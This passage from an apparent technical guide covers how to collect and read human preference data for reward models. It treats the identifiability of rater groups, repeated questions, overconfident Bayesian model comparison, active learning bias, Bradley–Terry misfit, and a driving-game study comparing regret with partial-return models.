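*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) examines when anonymous answers reveal what kinds of raters there are. In its model, a rater puts weights $\beta$ on known features of a reply, such as relevance and style. If two replies differ by $d$ in those features, the log-odds of choosing the first are $\beta \cdot d$. Each rater answers one question, and the number of raters is unlimited.

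Pairwise questions fail in this setting. If half the raters have weights $\beta$ and the other half have exactly opposite weights, the pooled rate is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta \cdot d) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-\beta \cdot d) = \tfrac12$$

for every pair of replies. A population of coin-flippers would give the same answers, and so would two opposed groups who cared about entirely different features. Raters with opposite weights always offset each other like this, so the pooled rates depend only on how far each outlook outnumbers its opposite.

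Asking raters to pick the best of three replies distinguishes raters with opposite preferences from raters who choose at random. Suppose the replies score −1, 0 and 1 on a single feature, and half the raters give that feature a weight of 2 and half a weight of −2. These raters choose the middle reply only 12% of the time, because nearly all of them find one of the extremes better. Raters choosing at random would pick it 33% of the time, and about 30 answers would usually be enough to tell the two groups apart.

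The general result, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues, needs only the favourite from each set of three, not a full ranking. But it has several conditions:

- The reward is a weighted sum of known features.
- The features vary continuously in every direction around zero.
- A rater's weights are unrelated to which replies they see.
- The distribution of weights does not have very heavy tails.

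Without known features to link the replies, larger choice sets can still leave rater types ambiguous. Suppose half the raters rank four replies ABCD and half rank them BADC. Their favourites from any set of replies occur exactly as often as if half had ranked them ABDC and half BACD, so the favourites don't show whether the raters who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. *Active Learning for Non-Parametric Choice Models* (2022) proves that no method can uniquely recover the set of rankings in such cases, and finds that these cases are likely even when the rankings are random. Asking the same rater to compare A with B and C with D would resolve the ambiguity.

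Pairwise answers may be enough if the developer can assume a small number of Bradley–Terry groups that aren't exact opposites. However, *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) describes the question as not fully understood for Bradley–Terry mixtures.

Chidambaram and colleagues also ran a simulation with three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated user answered one question about which phrase suited them best. With choices between two phrases, the trained models correctly predicted the opposed personalities' preferences 51.5% and 55.0% of the time. With choices among three, accuracy rose to 58.4% for both, but fell slightly for the third personality, from 65.1% to 63.4%. The gains were modest, and some of the improvement may have come from each three-way choice carrying more information.

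### What repeated answers reveal

If the developer knows which answers came from the same rater, pairwise questions become much more useful. Let $p_i$ be the rate at which rater $i$ chooses A over B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a result that amounts to

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i),$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two raters disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one rater gives two different answers to the same question. For SciArena's experts, these rates were about 18% and 6%, which implies a variance of 0.06, or a standard deviation of about 24 points between raters' individual rates.

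As shown earlier, repeating a question reveals whether a 50% rate comes from two settled camps or from raters who answer at random, but not why they answer at random. They may have weak preferences that vary from moment to moment, or they may think the replies are equally good and guess because they have to choose one. A "can't tell" option identifies the guessers. Saravanan and colleagues prove that separating all three cases requires both repeats and this option.

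They measure lasting disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means two equal and permanent camps. Their worst-case bound requires about 3,800 repeated pairs of answers and 15,300 single answers to classify one query correctly with 95% confidence when its true value is 0.2 from the cutoff. By the usual normal approximation, about 100 repeated pairs are enough to estimate that value to within 0.2 if the overall rate is already well known.

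Repeating a question shows how much raters differ on one pair, but not what their rankings are. Chidambaram and colleagues note that enough varied comparisons would identify a known rater's weights completely. But the number needed grows with the number of weights, which makes this impractical for a realistic reward model. A few well-chosen triples require far fewer comparisons and can show whether a rater is consistent.

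### Hard comparisons or different tastes?

As the snack example showed, hard comparisons and hidden groups can both explain failures of strong stochastic transitivity. Si compared the two explanations using the three nested classes of models described earlier. The first class uses a single scale, the second also allows difficulty that behaves like a distance, and the third allows any difficulty for any pair.

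Si calls a set of pooled rates collectively rationalizable by one of these classes if it is a weighted average of individual rates that each fit the class. The individuals can have any tastes, in any proportions. For three items, the first two classes lead to the same condition, the triangle inequality, so noise within raters doesn't loosen the limit. With up to six items, noisy single-scale raters can produce exactly the same pooled rates as a mixture of people with fixed rankings.

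The widest class raises the limit from 1 to 1.5. If Condorcet's three groups always preferred the higher-ranked of two neighbours in their rankings but guessed between their first and last choices, the pooled rates would form a cycle at 83% per pair. So if the 80% cycle came from many raters, pooling could still explain it.

Si reanalysed two experiments. In one, 31 people chose between every pair of 17 snacks, once each. In the other, people judged which of two distorted images looked more like the original, with 40 answers to each of 4,800 questions. The table shows how often the pooled rates violated each model, and how often randomly generated rates would satisfy it.

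| Model | Snacks: triples violating | Snacks: sets of five violating | Images: triples violating | Images: sets of five violating | Random rates that fit, sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scale for everyone | 41.8% | 99.0% | 29.8% | 92.6% | 0.002% |
| Distance-like difficulty | 10.7% | 57.7% | 3.4% | 24.6% | 0.5% |
| Any difficulty | 4.0% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 7.3% | 11.7% |
| Different tastes, one scale each | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 4.8% |

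Assuming different tastes fits the data better than assuming arbitrary difficulty, even though fewer random datasets would fit the first assumption. That is a strong argument against treating these violations as proof that some comparisons are hard. Some comparisons may still have been hard, since a population can have both different tastes and difficult choices. Sampling error also accounts for some of the violations in the first three rows, because with 31 people a rate near 50% has a standard error of about nine points.

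The snack data include a majority cycle. M&M's beat Fruit Snacks, Fruit Snacks beat Reese's, and Reese's beat M&M's, each by 18 votes to 13. Three equal groups with Condorcet's rankings would produce these rates if each person chose their preferred snack 74% of the time, but margins this small could also be due to chance.

A separate task gives better evidence of different tastes. The same people compared each snack with a 3 Musketeers bar ten times. On the questions about Fruit Snacks and M&M's, 26 of the 31 gave the same answer all ten times. Nine of them always ranked Fruit Snacks above the bar and M&M's below it, while six always did the reverse.

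Si's test uses only the pooled rates, which suits the image data because the public files don't identify raters. In the snack data, every person answered every pair, so an analyst could also test individual consistency more directly by looking for cycles within each person's answers.

### Language models as raters

A single rater might also hold several rankings and switch between them. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for this in seven open-weight language models. Because the raters were models, the findings apply most directly to developers who use AI judges.

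Each model compared every pair of 50 items on four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is bigger and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each question came in four wordings, with the items in both orders. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choice rates fell short of strong transitivity, then simulated how large the shortfall would be if one ordering and a freely fitted rising curve determined every rate. In nearly all cases, the real shortfall was too large to be sampling noise. It remained significant when they analysed each combination of wording and order separately, so position and phrasing don't explain it.

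They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with its own lapse rate. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and the half-lives. In the mixture for DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about cities, two components with a combined weight of 41% ranked Denver third by size and the main component ranked it 41st, though it is the 19th largest city in the United States. This looks more like confusion about one city than a difference in values.

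The evidence against a single ordering is much stronger than the evidence for a mixture of orderings. Gemma 3 12B's answers needed only one component on three of the four tasks, yet they violated strong transitivity on all four. A single Bradley–Terry component can't produce those violations, even with lapses, so they must have another cause, possibly hard comparisons. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orderings from correlated noise. In simulations, the fitting procedure recovered up to four components well but did worse with five, and some of the fitted models had nearly five.

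The answers also came from separate queries, and the mixture picks a component again for each one. As with anonymous human raters, we can't tell whether any two answers came from the same ordering. Putting all three comparisons in one conversation might help, but a model could then adjust its later answers to match its earlier ones.

### Dividing the budget between raters and repeats

Suppose a developer can collect 600 answers about three replies. The raters come from Condorcet's three groups, but each answer now has a 10% chance of being an error.

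| Plan | Standard error of each pooled rate | Standard error of the triangle inequality's left side | Shows cycles within raters? | Measures errors without assuming transitivity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 raters, one answer each | 3.4 points | 5.9 points | No | No |
| 200 raters, all three pairs once | 3.4 points | 3.7 points | Yes | No |
| 100 raters, all three pairs twice | 4.3 points | 3.7 points | Yes | Yes |

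Asking each rater about the whole triple doesn't make the individual rates less precise, because 200 different people still answer each pair. It makes the triangle inequality easier to test because, apart from errors, these raters all contribute the same amount to its left side. If raters were spread evenly over all six rankings, the standard error would fall by less, from 6.1 points to 4.6.

Asking each rater all three comparisons in a triple can also distinguish populations that pooled answers cannot. With a 10% error rate on each comparison, a rater with a fixed ranking gives cyclic answers 9% of the time, and a rater with cyclic preferences does so 73% of the time. It takes three or four raters, on average, to reach odds of 19 to 1 between a population of consistent raters and one in which everyone has cyclic preferences.

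The developer doesn't need to know the error rate to draw a conclusion from a large share of cycles. Suppose a single-scale rater ranks the replies ABC and prefers A to B with probability $p$, B to C with probability $q$, and A to C with probability $r$. If the answers are independent, the chance of a cycle is

$$pq(1-r) + (1-p)(1-q)\,r.$$

The chance of a cycle falls as $r$ rises, and strong transitivity requires $r$ to be at least as large as $p$ and $q$. If $p$ is the larger of the two, the chance is at most $p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 25%. This limit also applies to any mixture of such raters, so if significantly more than a quarter of raters answer in cycles, no collection of single-scale raters can explain it. Raters who find some pairs especially hard to compare could answer in cycles up to 50% of the time, and only raters with cyclic preferences could exceed that.

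Repeats are more expensive. If $R$ raters each answer the same pair $k$ times, the variance of the pooled rate is

$$\frac{1}{R}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{k}\right).$$

For raters like SciArena's experts, the two terms in the bracket are about 0.06 and $0.03/k$. Two answers from each of 50 experts are about as precise as one answer from each of 60. Repeats make more sense when recruiting is expensive. If training a rater costs as much as 12 answers, about 2.4 answers per expert gives the most precise pooled rate for a fixed budget.

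Repeated questions are even less useful when raters copy their earlier answers. In Si's simulations, each of 500 raters answered ten questions about three pairs, and the pooled rates exceeded the triangle limit by 0.06. The test detected this excess 83% of the time when repeated answers were independent, but only 65% when raters always copied their first answer.

A sensible compromise is to ask everyone one triple and ask only some raters to repeat it, much as Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeats on a smaller subset. With 600 answers, 166 raters could answer the triple once and 34 of them could answer it again. The 102 repeated answers would be enough to estimate a 10% error rate to within about five percentage points, if the rate is the same for all three pairs. The developer should scatter the questions among unrelated ones so that raters don't notice the triple and make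 their answers consistent. Raters willing to answer more should get new triples before more repeats, because answers from the same people on several triples also show which preferences go together.

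## Reading the result when no family is right

Suppose a study ends with a probability of 99% for the Bradley–Terry model. Bayes' rule gives family $m$, after answers $y$, the probability

$$p(m \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid m)\,p(m)}{\sum_k p(y \mid k)\,p(k)}.$$

The probabilities are calculated over only the families on the developer's list, so they add up to one even if every family describes the raters badly. With one rival and even starting odds, a 99% probability for the Bradley–Terry model means that the answers to the developer's queries are 99 times as probable under that model as under the rival. It doesn't mean that the model is 99% likely to be true.

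### Confident results from wrong families

When none of the families is right, the probability of one of them can still come close to 100% by chance. In the earlier query, the first family predicts that 80% of raters will choose A, and the second predicts 40%. Suppose the true rate is 61.3%. Each answer of A raises the log-odds of the first family by 0.69, and each answer of B lowers them by 1.10. At this rate the rises and falls cancel on average, so the two families are equally wrong. In any one study, though, the log-odds drift. After 100 answers, one family or the other has a probability above 99% in about 61% of studies. After 1,000 answers, this happens in 87% of studies, and the two families are about equally likely to be the one favored.

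*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) describes this behaviour in the reconstruction of evolutionary trees, where biologists had long noticed suspiciously high probabilities. Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found it in a well-known comparison of nine models of the economy, which gave one model a probability of 0.99. They resampled the data 1,000 times and repeated the comparison each time. In 35% of the samples one model had a probability above 0.99, but which model it was varied among five of the nine.

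Oelrich and colleagues found that, in linear regression, the evidence for one model over another varies more from sample to sample when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when each has flexibility that the other lacks, and when both underestimate the randomness in the data. The first condition is a problem for this approach, because diagnostic queries are those where the families' predictions are far apart. If the two families above had predicted 64% and 58%, a probability over 99% after 100 answers would be very rare. A developer can get some protection by resampling the raters in the same way and checking whether the winner changes.

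### Checking the winner on its own

An absolute check tests whether the winning family could plausibly have produced the answers, regardless of what its rivals predicted. In the example, when the first family wins after 100 answers, raters have typically chosen A about 67 times. The family predicts 80, which is more than three standard errors away, so it fails the check even though its probability is 99%.

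Xing did this for a whole set of pairs in an analysis of Chatbot Arena votes. Xing fitted the Bradley–Terry model to votes on 74 pairs of language models, then simulated new votes from the fit 2,000 times, keeping the number of votes per pair the same. The test statistic was a likelihood ratio comparing the fit with a model that gives every pair its own rate. It was 70.6 for the real votes, and fewer than 1% of the simulations reached that value.

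The same number also gives the size of the misfit. With 32 language models there are 31 free scores for 74 pairs, so chance alone should produce a ratio of about 43. The observed ratio exceeds that by 27.6. Dividing this excess by twice the 15,001 votes gives 0.0009 natural units per vote, which is the 0.0013 bits mentioned earlier. Near an even split, this is a typical error of about two percentage points in the predicted rate.

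*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) recommends a Bayesian version, the posterior predictive check, which also compares simulated data with real data. The developer should compare features that the family's parameters can't be adjusted to match, such as the share of raters who answer in cycles or who change their answer to a repeated question. Held-out log-likelihood doesn't work as an absolute check, because a low value may only mean that raters often answer at random.

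A good result in a model recovery test is no substitute either. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* calls successfully recovering a model's parameters a best-case scenario, because the real process behind people's behaviour is probably more complex than any model of it.

### Active learning bias

If an algorithm chose the queries adaptively, the winning family may also pass an absolute check because it fits those queries well, even though it fits most others badly. In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) studied this problem. Active learning bias occurs when adaptive selection leaves a model predicting worse, across all the cases of interest, than the best version of that model could.

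An adaptation of their introductory example shows how this happens. Suppose the replies in each pair differ in accuracy by an amount $x$ between 0 and 1, and the true log-odds of choosing the more accurate reply are $x^2$. In the developer's family, the log-odds are $\beta x$.

1. The algorithm looks for the pairs that reveal most about $\beta$. Changing $\beta$ has the largest effect at $x = 1$, so it selects only pairs with the largest difference.
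2. Raters choose the more accurate reply in 73% of these pairs. The estimate of $\beta$ settles at 1, which fits perfectly.
3. Further answers make the estimate more certain. None of them contradicts the family, so the algorithm has no reason to try other pairs.
4. At $x = 0.5$, the fitted family predicts that raters will choose the more accurate reply 62% of the time. The true rate is 56%.

Randomly chosen pairs would give a $\beta$ of about 0.74. The family would then predict 59% at $x = 0.5$ and 68% at $x = 1$, both slightly wrong, but its average squared error in log-odds over the whole range would be 0.0125 instead of 0.033. If the true log-odds had been proportional to $x$, selecting only the most different pairs would have been the most efficient choice and done no harm.

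Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split this kind of error into parts. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $\bar f$ the family's best approximation to it, and $\hat f$ the fitted version. The average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\big].$$

In the example, the first term is 0.0125, which no choice of queries can reduce. The second is 0.021 and comes entirely from asking about unrepresentative pairs. The third is zero for straight-line fits like this one, but in other families it can be positive or negative, so an unrepresentative sample sometimes happens to offset the family's own error. Tang and colleagues designed a selection rule that accounts for all of this, and it led to better predictions in their experiments than rules that selected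 queries for informativeness alone, representativeness alone, or both.

### Simulations of risky choice

Sloman and colleagues also simulated people deciding whether to accept gambles. They generated 200 gambles, each offering a gain $G$ with probability $p$ and otherwise a loss $L$. The fitted family was a simple version of expected utility theory, in which the probability of accepting is

$$\sigma\Big(\varepsilon\big[\,pG^{\alpha} - (1-p)L^{\alpha}\,\big]\Big).$$

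$\alpha$ describes how the person values money, and $\varepsilon$ sets how closely choices follow those values. The analysis estimated $\alpha$ from 100 choices, using gambles selected either adaptively or at random, and tested the predictions on all 200. It repeated this 1,000 times.

When the simulated people followed expected utility theory, there was no bias. Adaptive and random selection both ended up predicting almost as well as the true model, and adaptive selection reached that accuracy sooner. When the people followed prospect theory, with parameters that expected utility theory could not imitate, adaptive selection made the predictions systematically worse than random selection did. The bias was generally larger when the family was further from the truth, though this relationship was looser than in the linear regression simulations.

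Assuming that choices were ten times less sensitive to value than they really were ($\varepsilon = 0.1$ instead of 1) made adaptive selection safer. In the regression simulations, assuming more noise helped almost as much when the queries stayed the same, so the benefit came mainly from less confident predictions rather than from better queries. But each answer then has less influence, so a study needs more answers.

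These simulations were about estimating one family's parameters, not choosing between families. They matter most to a developer who wants to reuse the diagnostic answers as training data. Valentin and colleagues warn that the effects of a wrong model may be especially severe when each query depends on earlier answers, which is one reason they fixed their design in advance.

Statisticians are developing selection rules that are less easily misled. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) picks the design with the highest worst-case information gain when the truth may differ from the assumed model by up to a set amount. Without that limit, the worst case would always be that the answers reveal nothing. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports a method that can match the standard one when the model is right and tends to beat it when the model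 is wrong. Neither method removes the need for an absolute check.

### How the prior steers the queries

Even if the true family is on the list, a poor prior can have much the same effect as a wrong family. *Knowing what to know* (Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell, 2023) describes two roles for the prior in an adaptive study. It is the starting point for learning, and a vague prior is often acceptable for that purpose. It also determines which queries look informative, and in that role a vague prior amounts to a definite and possibly false claim about the raters.

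For example, suppose the developer assumes that replies' scores are spread evenly between −10 and 10. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that about 9% of answers will change when raters see the same pair again. If the developer instead assumes a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts 36%. In the earlier study of ChatGPT users, 32% of answers changed. That result would count heavily against the Bradley–Terry model under the first prior but hardly at all under the second.

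Sloman and colleagues found that a wrong prior did little harm to adaptive design when the aim was to estimate parameters. In simulated ability tests with 31 questions, adaptive selection with a wrong prior even beat a fixed set of questions with the right prior. But in simulations of memory, the fixed design with the right prior generally beat the adaptive one with a poor prior. Adaptive selection was still better when both used the same prior.

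Choosing between models went much worse. In the simulations, people's forgetting followed either a power curve or an exponential curve, and the analysis used a prior that didn't match the population. The analysis at first favoured the wrong curve, and did so more strongly with adaptive selection than with a fixed design.

The reason is clearest with the prior that spread both parameters of each curve evenly between 0 and 1, under which the exponential curve predicts an average of 5% recall after ten seconds and the power curve predicts 19%. One correct answer at that delay multiplies the odds of the power curve by 3.8. But in the simulated population, people with exponential forgetting recalled about 59% of items after ten seconds, so most of them would appear to follow the power curve. An adaptive algorithm chooses queries that seem to separate the models this strongly, without checking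 whether the models' predictions are accurate.

They suggest simulating populations that differ from the prior to see whether the design still finds the right model. They also propose a selection rule that sometimes tries queries whose value is uncertain, instead of always picking the one that looks most informative, but leave thorough testing to future work. Estimating each model's parameters before choosing between models can help too. One earlier study of how people value delayed rewards used three-quarters of each experiment for this, though they warn that the extra queries can cost too much. Choosing queries for their information about the model and its parameters together brought no consistent improvement, though they had hoped it would solve the problem.

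### What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers

A developer may decide to use the Bradley–Terry model even though it fails an absolute check. The fitted scores are then the ones whose predictions come closest to the true choice rates, with each pair weighted by how often raters compared it.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this on two simulated sets of answers that had the same closest-fitting Bradley–Terry scores. Only the first set followed the Bradley–Terry model. With about 131,000 comparisons, training recovered the scores well in both cases. The average error in predicted choice rates was 2.8 percentage points for the first set and 6.6 for the second, and most of the second error would remain however much data the developer collected.

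When the scores can't match every pair, the weights determine which pairs the model gets wrong. Let $\ell_{AB}$ be the true log-odds of A over B, and $w_{AB}$ the share of comparisons between them. For three items with rates not too far from 50%, Xing's general result reduces to

$$\hat\ell_{AB} = \ell_{AB} - S\,\frac{1/w_{AB}}{1/w_{AB} + 1/w_{BC} + 1/w_{CA}}, \qquad S = \ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA}.$$

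$S$ is the sum of the log-odds around the loop, which would be zero if the Bradley–Terry model were true. The fit spreads this discrepancy over the three pairs, giving the largest shares to the pairs with the fewest comparisons.

In the earlier example of uneven attention, raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. With equal numbers of comparisons, the model ranks B first. Solving the full model without the approximation shows that A moves into first place once A–B makes up more than 42% of the comparisons, with the rest divided equally, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. An adaptive algorithm sets these shares as a side effect of selecting informative queries, so a reward trained directly on the answers partly reflects which queries the algorithm selected.

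*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) weights every pair equally when defining the target scores, regardless of how often raters compared each one. This makes the target independent of the sampling, but not necessarily closer to what the majority wants. In the example, B ranks first under this target, although 60% of raters prefer A to B.

The choice of training pairs also affects how accurate a reward model is on new pairs. Pukdee and colleagues trained four reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, and tested them all on general instruction-following. The two trained mainly on safety-related comparisons were 74% and 75% accurate, while the one trained on the same kind of pairs as the test was 82% accurate. Diagnostic queries are an even narrower selection, so it is better to train the final reward model on ordinary pairs.

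### A procedure for reading the result

1. **Set the stopping rule before the first query.** If one of the families is right and its prior matches the raters, a threshold of 99 to 1 is fairly safe. The chance that a particular wrong rival ever reaches those odds against the true family is at most 1 in 99, however often the developer checks. If both families are wrong, there is no such guarantee. In the example with a true rate of 61.3%, one of them always gets there eventually, after a little over 30 answers on average. The rule should therefore also set a minimum number of answers, to allow for early mistakes caused by the prior, and a maximum, after which the result is "undecided".
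2. **Reserve a random sample of queries.** About a fifth of the budget seems reasonable. The developer draws these from the pairs that the reward model will have to judge, mixes them in throughout the study, and keeps their answers out of both the adaptive selection and the choice of winner. Some should be whole triples and repeated pairs.
3. **Test the winner on that sample.** The developer groups the queries by predicted rate and compares each group with the observed rate, then does the same for cycles and changed answers. A group of 100 answers has a standard error of up to five points, so it will reliably reveal only errors of about 14 points or more.
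4. **Fit a broader family that contains the rivals.** For the Bradley–Terry model and a family that adds a cyclic term $c_{AB}$, the log-odds could be $r_A - r_B + \lambda c_{AB}$. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the first family and setting it to 1 gives the second.

*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* favours the last step over choosing or averaging among separate models. Oelrich and colleagues' results support this, since neighbouring values of $\lambda$ make similar predictions. An estimate of $\lambda = 0.3 \pm 0.1$ is also more useful than a 99% probability for one family, because it shows that neither family is right and roughly how far off each one is. If the broader family also fails on the random sample, the cause may be outside all the families, such as unclear instructions or a position effect.

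### When the winning family matters

One family can win decisively even when the choice of family makes no practical difference. The most direct way to check whether it matters is to fit a reward from each family to the same ordinary training pairs, then use each reward to pick the best of several replies to each of many prompts.

Suppose the two rewards choose different replies on 10% of prompts, and on those prompts raters prefer the winning family's choice 55% of the time. The winning family's overall win rate is then 50.5%, counting identical choices as ties. Confirming such a small advantage on randomly chosen prompts would take nearly 80,000 comparisons if raters had to guess between identical replies. Asking only about prompts where the rewards disagree takes about 800. If the rewards disagree on almost no prompts, the developer can keep the simpler family without asking raters anything.

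Swapping the logistic curve for the normal one will usually make little practical difference. A result in favour of hidden groups is more likely to matter, because a reward fitted to pooled answers can favour a reply that a large minority strongly dislikes. In that case a 55% win rate isn't enough to settle the choice, and the developer should look at each group's preferences separately.

The comparison should also include replies from a language model trained on each reward. Training pushes the model towards whatever scores highest, including unusual replies that the original pairs didn't cover. Two rewards that agree on ordinary replies may disagree on the unusual ones.

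## A full case: reward collected or quality of decisions

Someone who watches a few seconds of a robot or a game might judge the clip by the reward collected or by the quality of the decisions. Knox and colleagues tested these two model families in 2022 with crowd workers and a simple driving game. Both families use the logistic curve with a single scale factor, so they differ only in the quantity that raters compare. The team taught the raters the game's rewards, so it could compute both quantities for any stretch of behaviour and had to fit only the scale factor, which sets how strongly a given difference sways a rater. Most developers can't compute these quantities in advance, because they are still trying to learn the reward.

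### The two formulas

Call a short stretch of behaviour a segment, and let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$. The partial return of segment A is the sum of its rewards, and the family assumes that raters compare these sums:

$$R_A = \sum_t r_t, \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma(R_A - R_B).$$

Regret needs two more quantities. $V^*(s)$ is the most reward an agent can expect to collect from situation $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the most it can expect if its next action is $a$. The regret of a segment adds up the shortfalls:

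$$G_A = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad P(A \succ B) = \sigma(G_B - G_A).$$

A segment of perfect decisions has zero regret. If every action has a certain result, the values of the intermediate positions cancel, which leaves

$$G_A = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[R_A + V^*(\text{end})\right].$$

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Segment A moves two steps towards the goal, and segment B moves two steps away from it. Both partial returns are −2, so the first family predicts an even split. A has zero regret, but B has a regret of 4 because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The second family therefore predicts that 98% of raters will prefer A.

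The families can also predict opposite majorities. In another of the team's examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return, since it hasn't yet incurred a penalty, but the second has the lower regret.

If both segments start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, the two families make identical predictions, so comparing these whole runs can't tell the families apart. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole runs partly because the predictions match. It relies on the 2022 finding that regret predicts people's answers better than total reward does, but with whole runs it can simulate those answers from total reward alone.

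### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding a constant to the score of every chatbot reply is harmless, but adding a constant to the reward for every step may not be. If each step earns an extra $c$, the partial return of a segment with $n$ steps rises by $nc$. When both segments have the same length, the extra amounts cancel and predicted preferences stay the same.

In the example above, adding 2 to the reward for each step changes it from −1 to 1. Both partial returns rise from −2 to 2, so the family still predicts an even split. But an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every step should never reach the goal, which is the opposite of what the raters wanted. Under the partial-return model, no number of answers on equal-length segments can distinguish these two rewards.

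The constant matters only in tasks of variable length. If every run lasts 100 steps, it adds the same amount to each run and doesn't change which behaviour is best. Regret avoids the problem because it depends on what the agent could still earn later. Adding the constant makes heading for the goal a mistake, so the preferences that regret predicts change too. Knox and colleagues proved that if regret generates the answers, an unlimited number of them covering every pair of segments of a given length always determines the best behaviour.

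### Choosing the pairs

The game shows a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars and hitting a sheep costs 50, and either event ends the run. Each move costs 1 dollar on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Collecting a coin earns 1 dollar, and hitting a roadblock costs an extra 1.

The team listed every three-step segment and paired each with every other, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. It then placed each pair on a chart. The vertical position, $y$, is A's partial return minus B's. The horizontal position, $x$, is the difference in how much each segment improved the van's prospects, measured by the change in $V^*$ from start to end. The difference in regret is then simply

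$$G_B - G_A = x + y.$$

The families disagree whenever $y$ and $x + y$ have opposite signs. For example, A might collect 1 dollar more than B ($y = 1$) while B improves its prospects by 3 dollars more than A ($x = -3$). Partial return favours A, and regret favours B.

Knox and colleagues chose points on this chart, many of them in the region of disagreement, and kept only the pairs that fell on those points. At each point they sorted pairs into bins by whether the segments ended the run and whether they shared a start or an end. They drew up to 20 pairs from each of four bins, and each rater saw a random selection from this pool.

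Covering the chart also let them hold one quantity fixed while the other varied. They looked separately at pairs whose partial returns differed by 1 dollar and by 2 dollars. In both groups, raters still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3. This is good evidence against partial return because it doesn't depend on the logistic curve or the scale factor.

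### Could the training and filtering favour one family?

The team recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants learned the game by driving the van, compared 40 to 50 pairs each, and then took a seven-question quiz. The team removed 58 people who scored below 4.5 out of 7, and another 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 people gave 1,812 usable answers on 1,245 different pairs.

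The sheep check removed anyone who made even one mistake on it, which was 41% of the people who had passed the quiz. It looks neutral, since both families count a collision as a disaster, but it probably excluded many ordinary raters who made occasional mistakes. That may explain why adding a lapse rate to the models didn't improve their fit at all, which surprised the team. Lapses are easiest to see on the most obvious pairs, and the check had removed everyone who erred on those.

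The quiz is more worrying. Two of its questions asked whether hitting a roadblock or driving on brick is ever a good choice, and the right answer was yes, in certain circumstances. These questions favored people who accept a loss now for a gain later, which is how raters judge segments under the regret model. However, someone who got only these two wrong would still have passed with 5 points.

The instructions may also have encouraged raters to think ahead, because they described the goal as maximising the van's overall profit. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) provides a check on this. In several of its experiments, the practice screens for the control groups showed only the "score so far", which is partial return. If anything, that should have favoured partial return. Yet in one such group, regret correctly predicted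 69% of answers and partial return 54%. Most of the segments were random moves, so regret's advantage doesn't depend on the original study's choice of pairs either. These raters had to pass a similar quiz, though, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of using a quiz to select raters.

### The losses

Knox and colleagues fitted each model to nine-tenths of the answers and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. The table shows the average loss per answer. The last column converts this loss into the probability the model typically gave the answer the rater chose.

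| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50.0% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 53.8% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56.4% |
| Three weights | 0.548 | 57.8% |

The gap of 0.047 per answer between partial return and regret adds up, over 1,812 answers, to about 85 units of log-likelihood in favour of regret. The evidence is weaker than this total suggests because the answers came from the same 50 people and so aren't independent. Even if the total were a tenth as large, the odds for regret would still be about 5,000 to 1.

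The three-weight model gives separate weights to the value of the starting position, the partial return and the value of the final position, so it includes both families. Weights of 0, 1 and 0 give the partial return model, and weights of −1, 1 and 1 give the regret model. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94.

Raters therefore counted where the van ended up almost as much as the money it made on the way, but gave its starting position only about half the weight that regret requires. Regret is the better of the two original families, but it is still misspecified, since the three-weight model beats it by about 45 units of log-likelihood. The weights are more informative than knowing which family fits better, because they show that regret's main error is overweighting the starting position.

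### The second round of queries

The team had first collected 1,437 answers and used them to learn a reward with each family. It then computed the best behaviour under each learned reward and scored that behaviour by the true reward, on a scale where random driving gets 0 and perfect driving gets 1. The regret family scored 0.999, while the partial return family scored −12.7, far worse than random driving.

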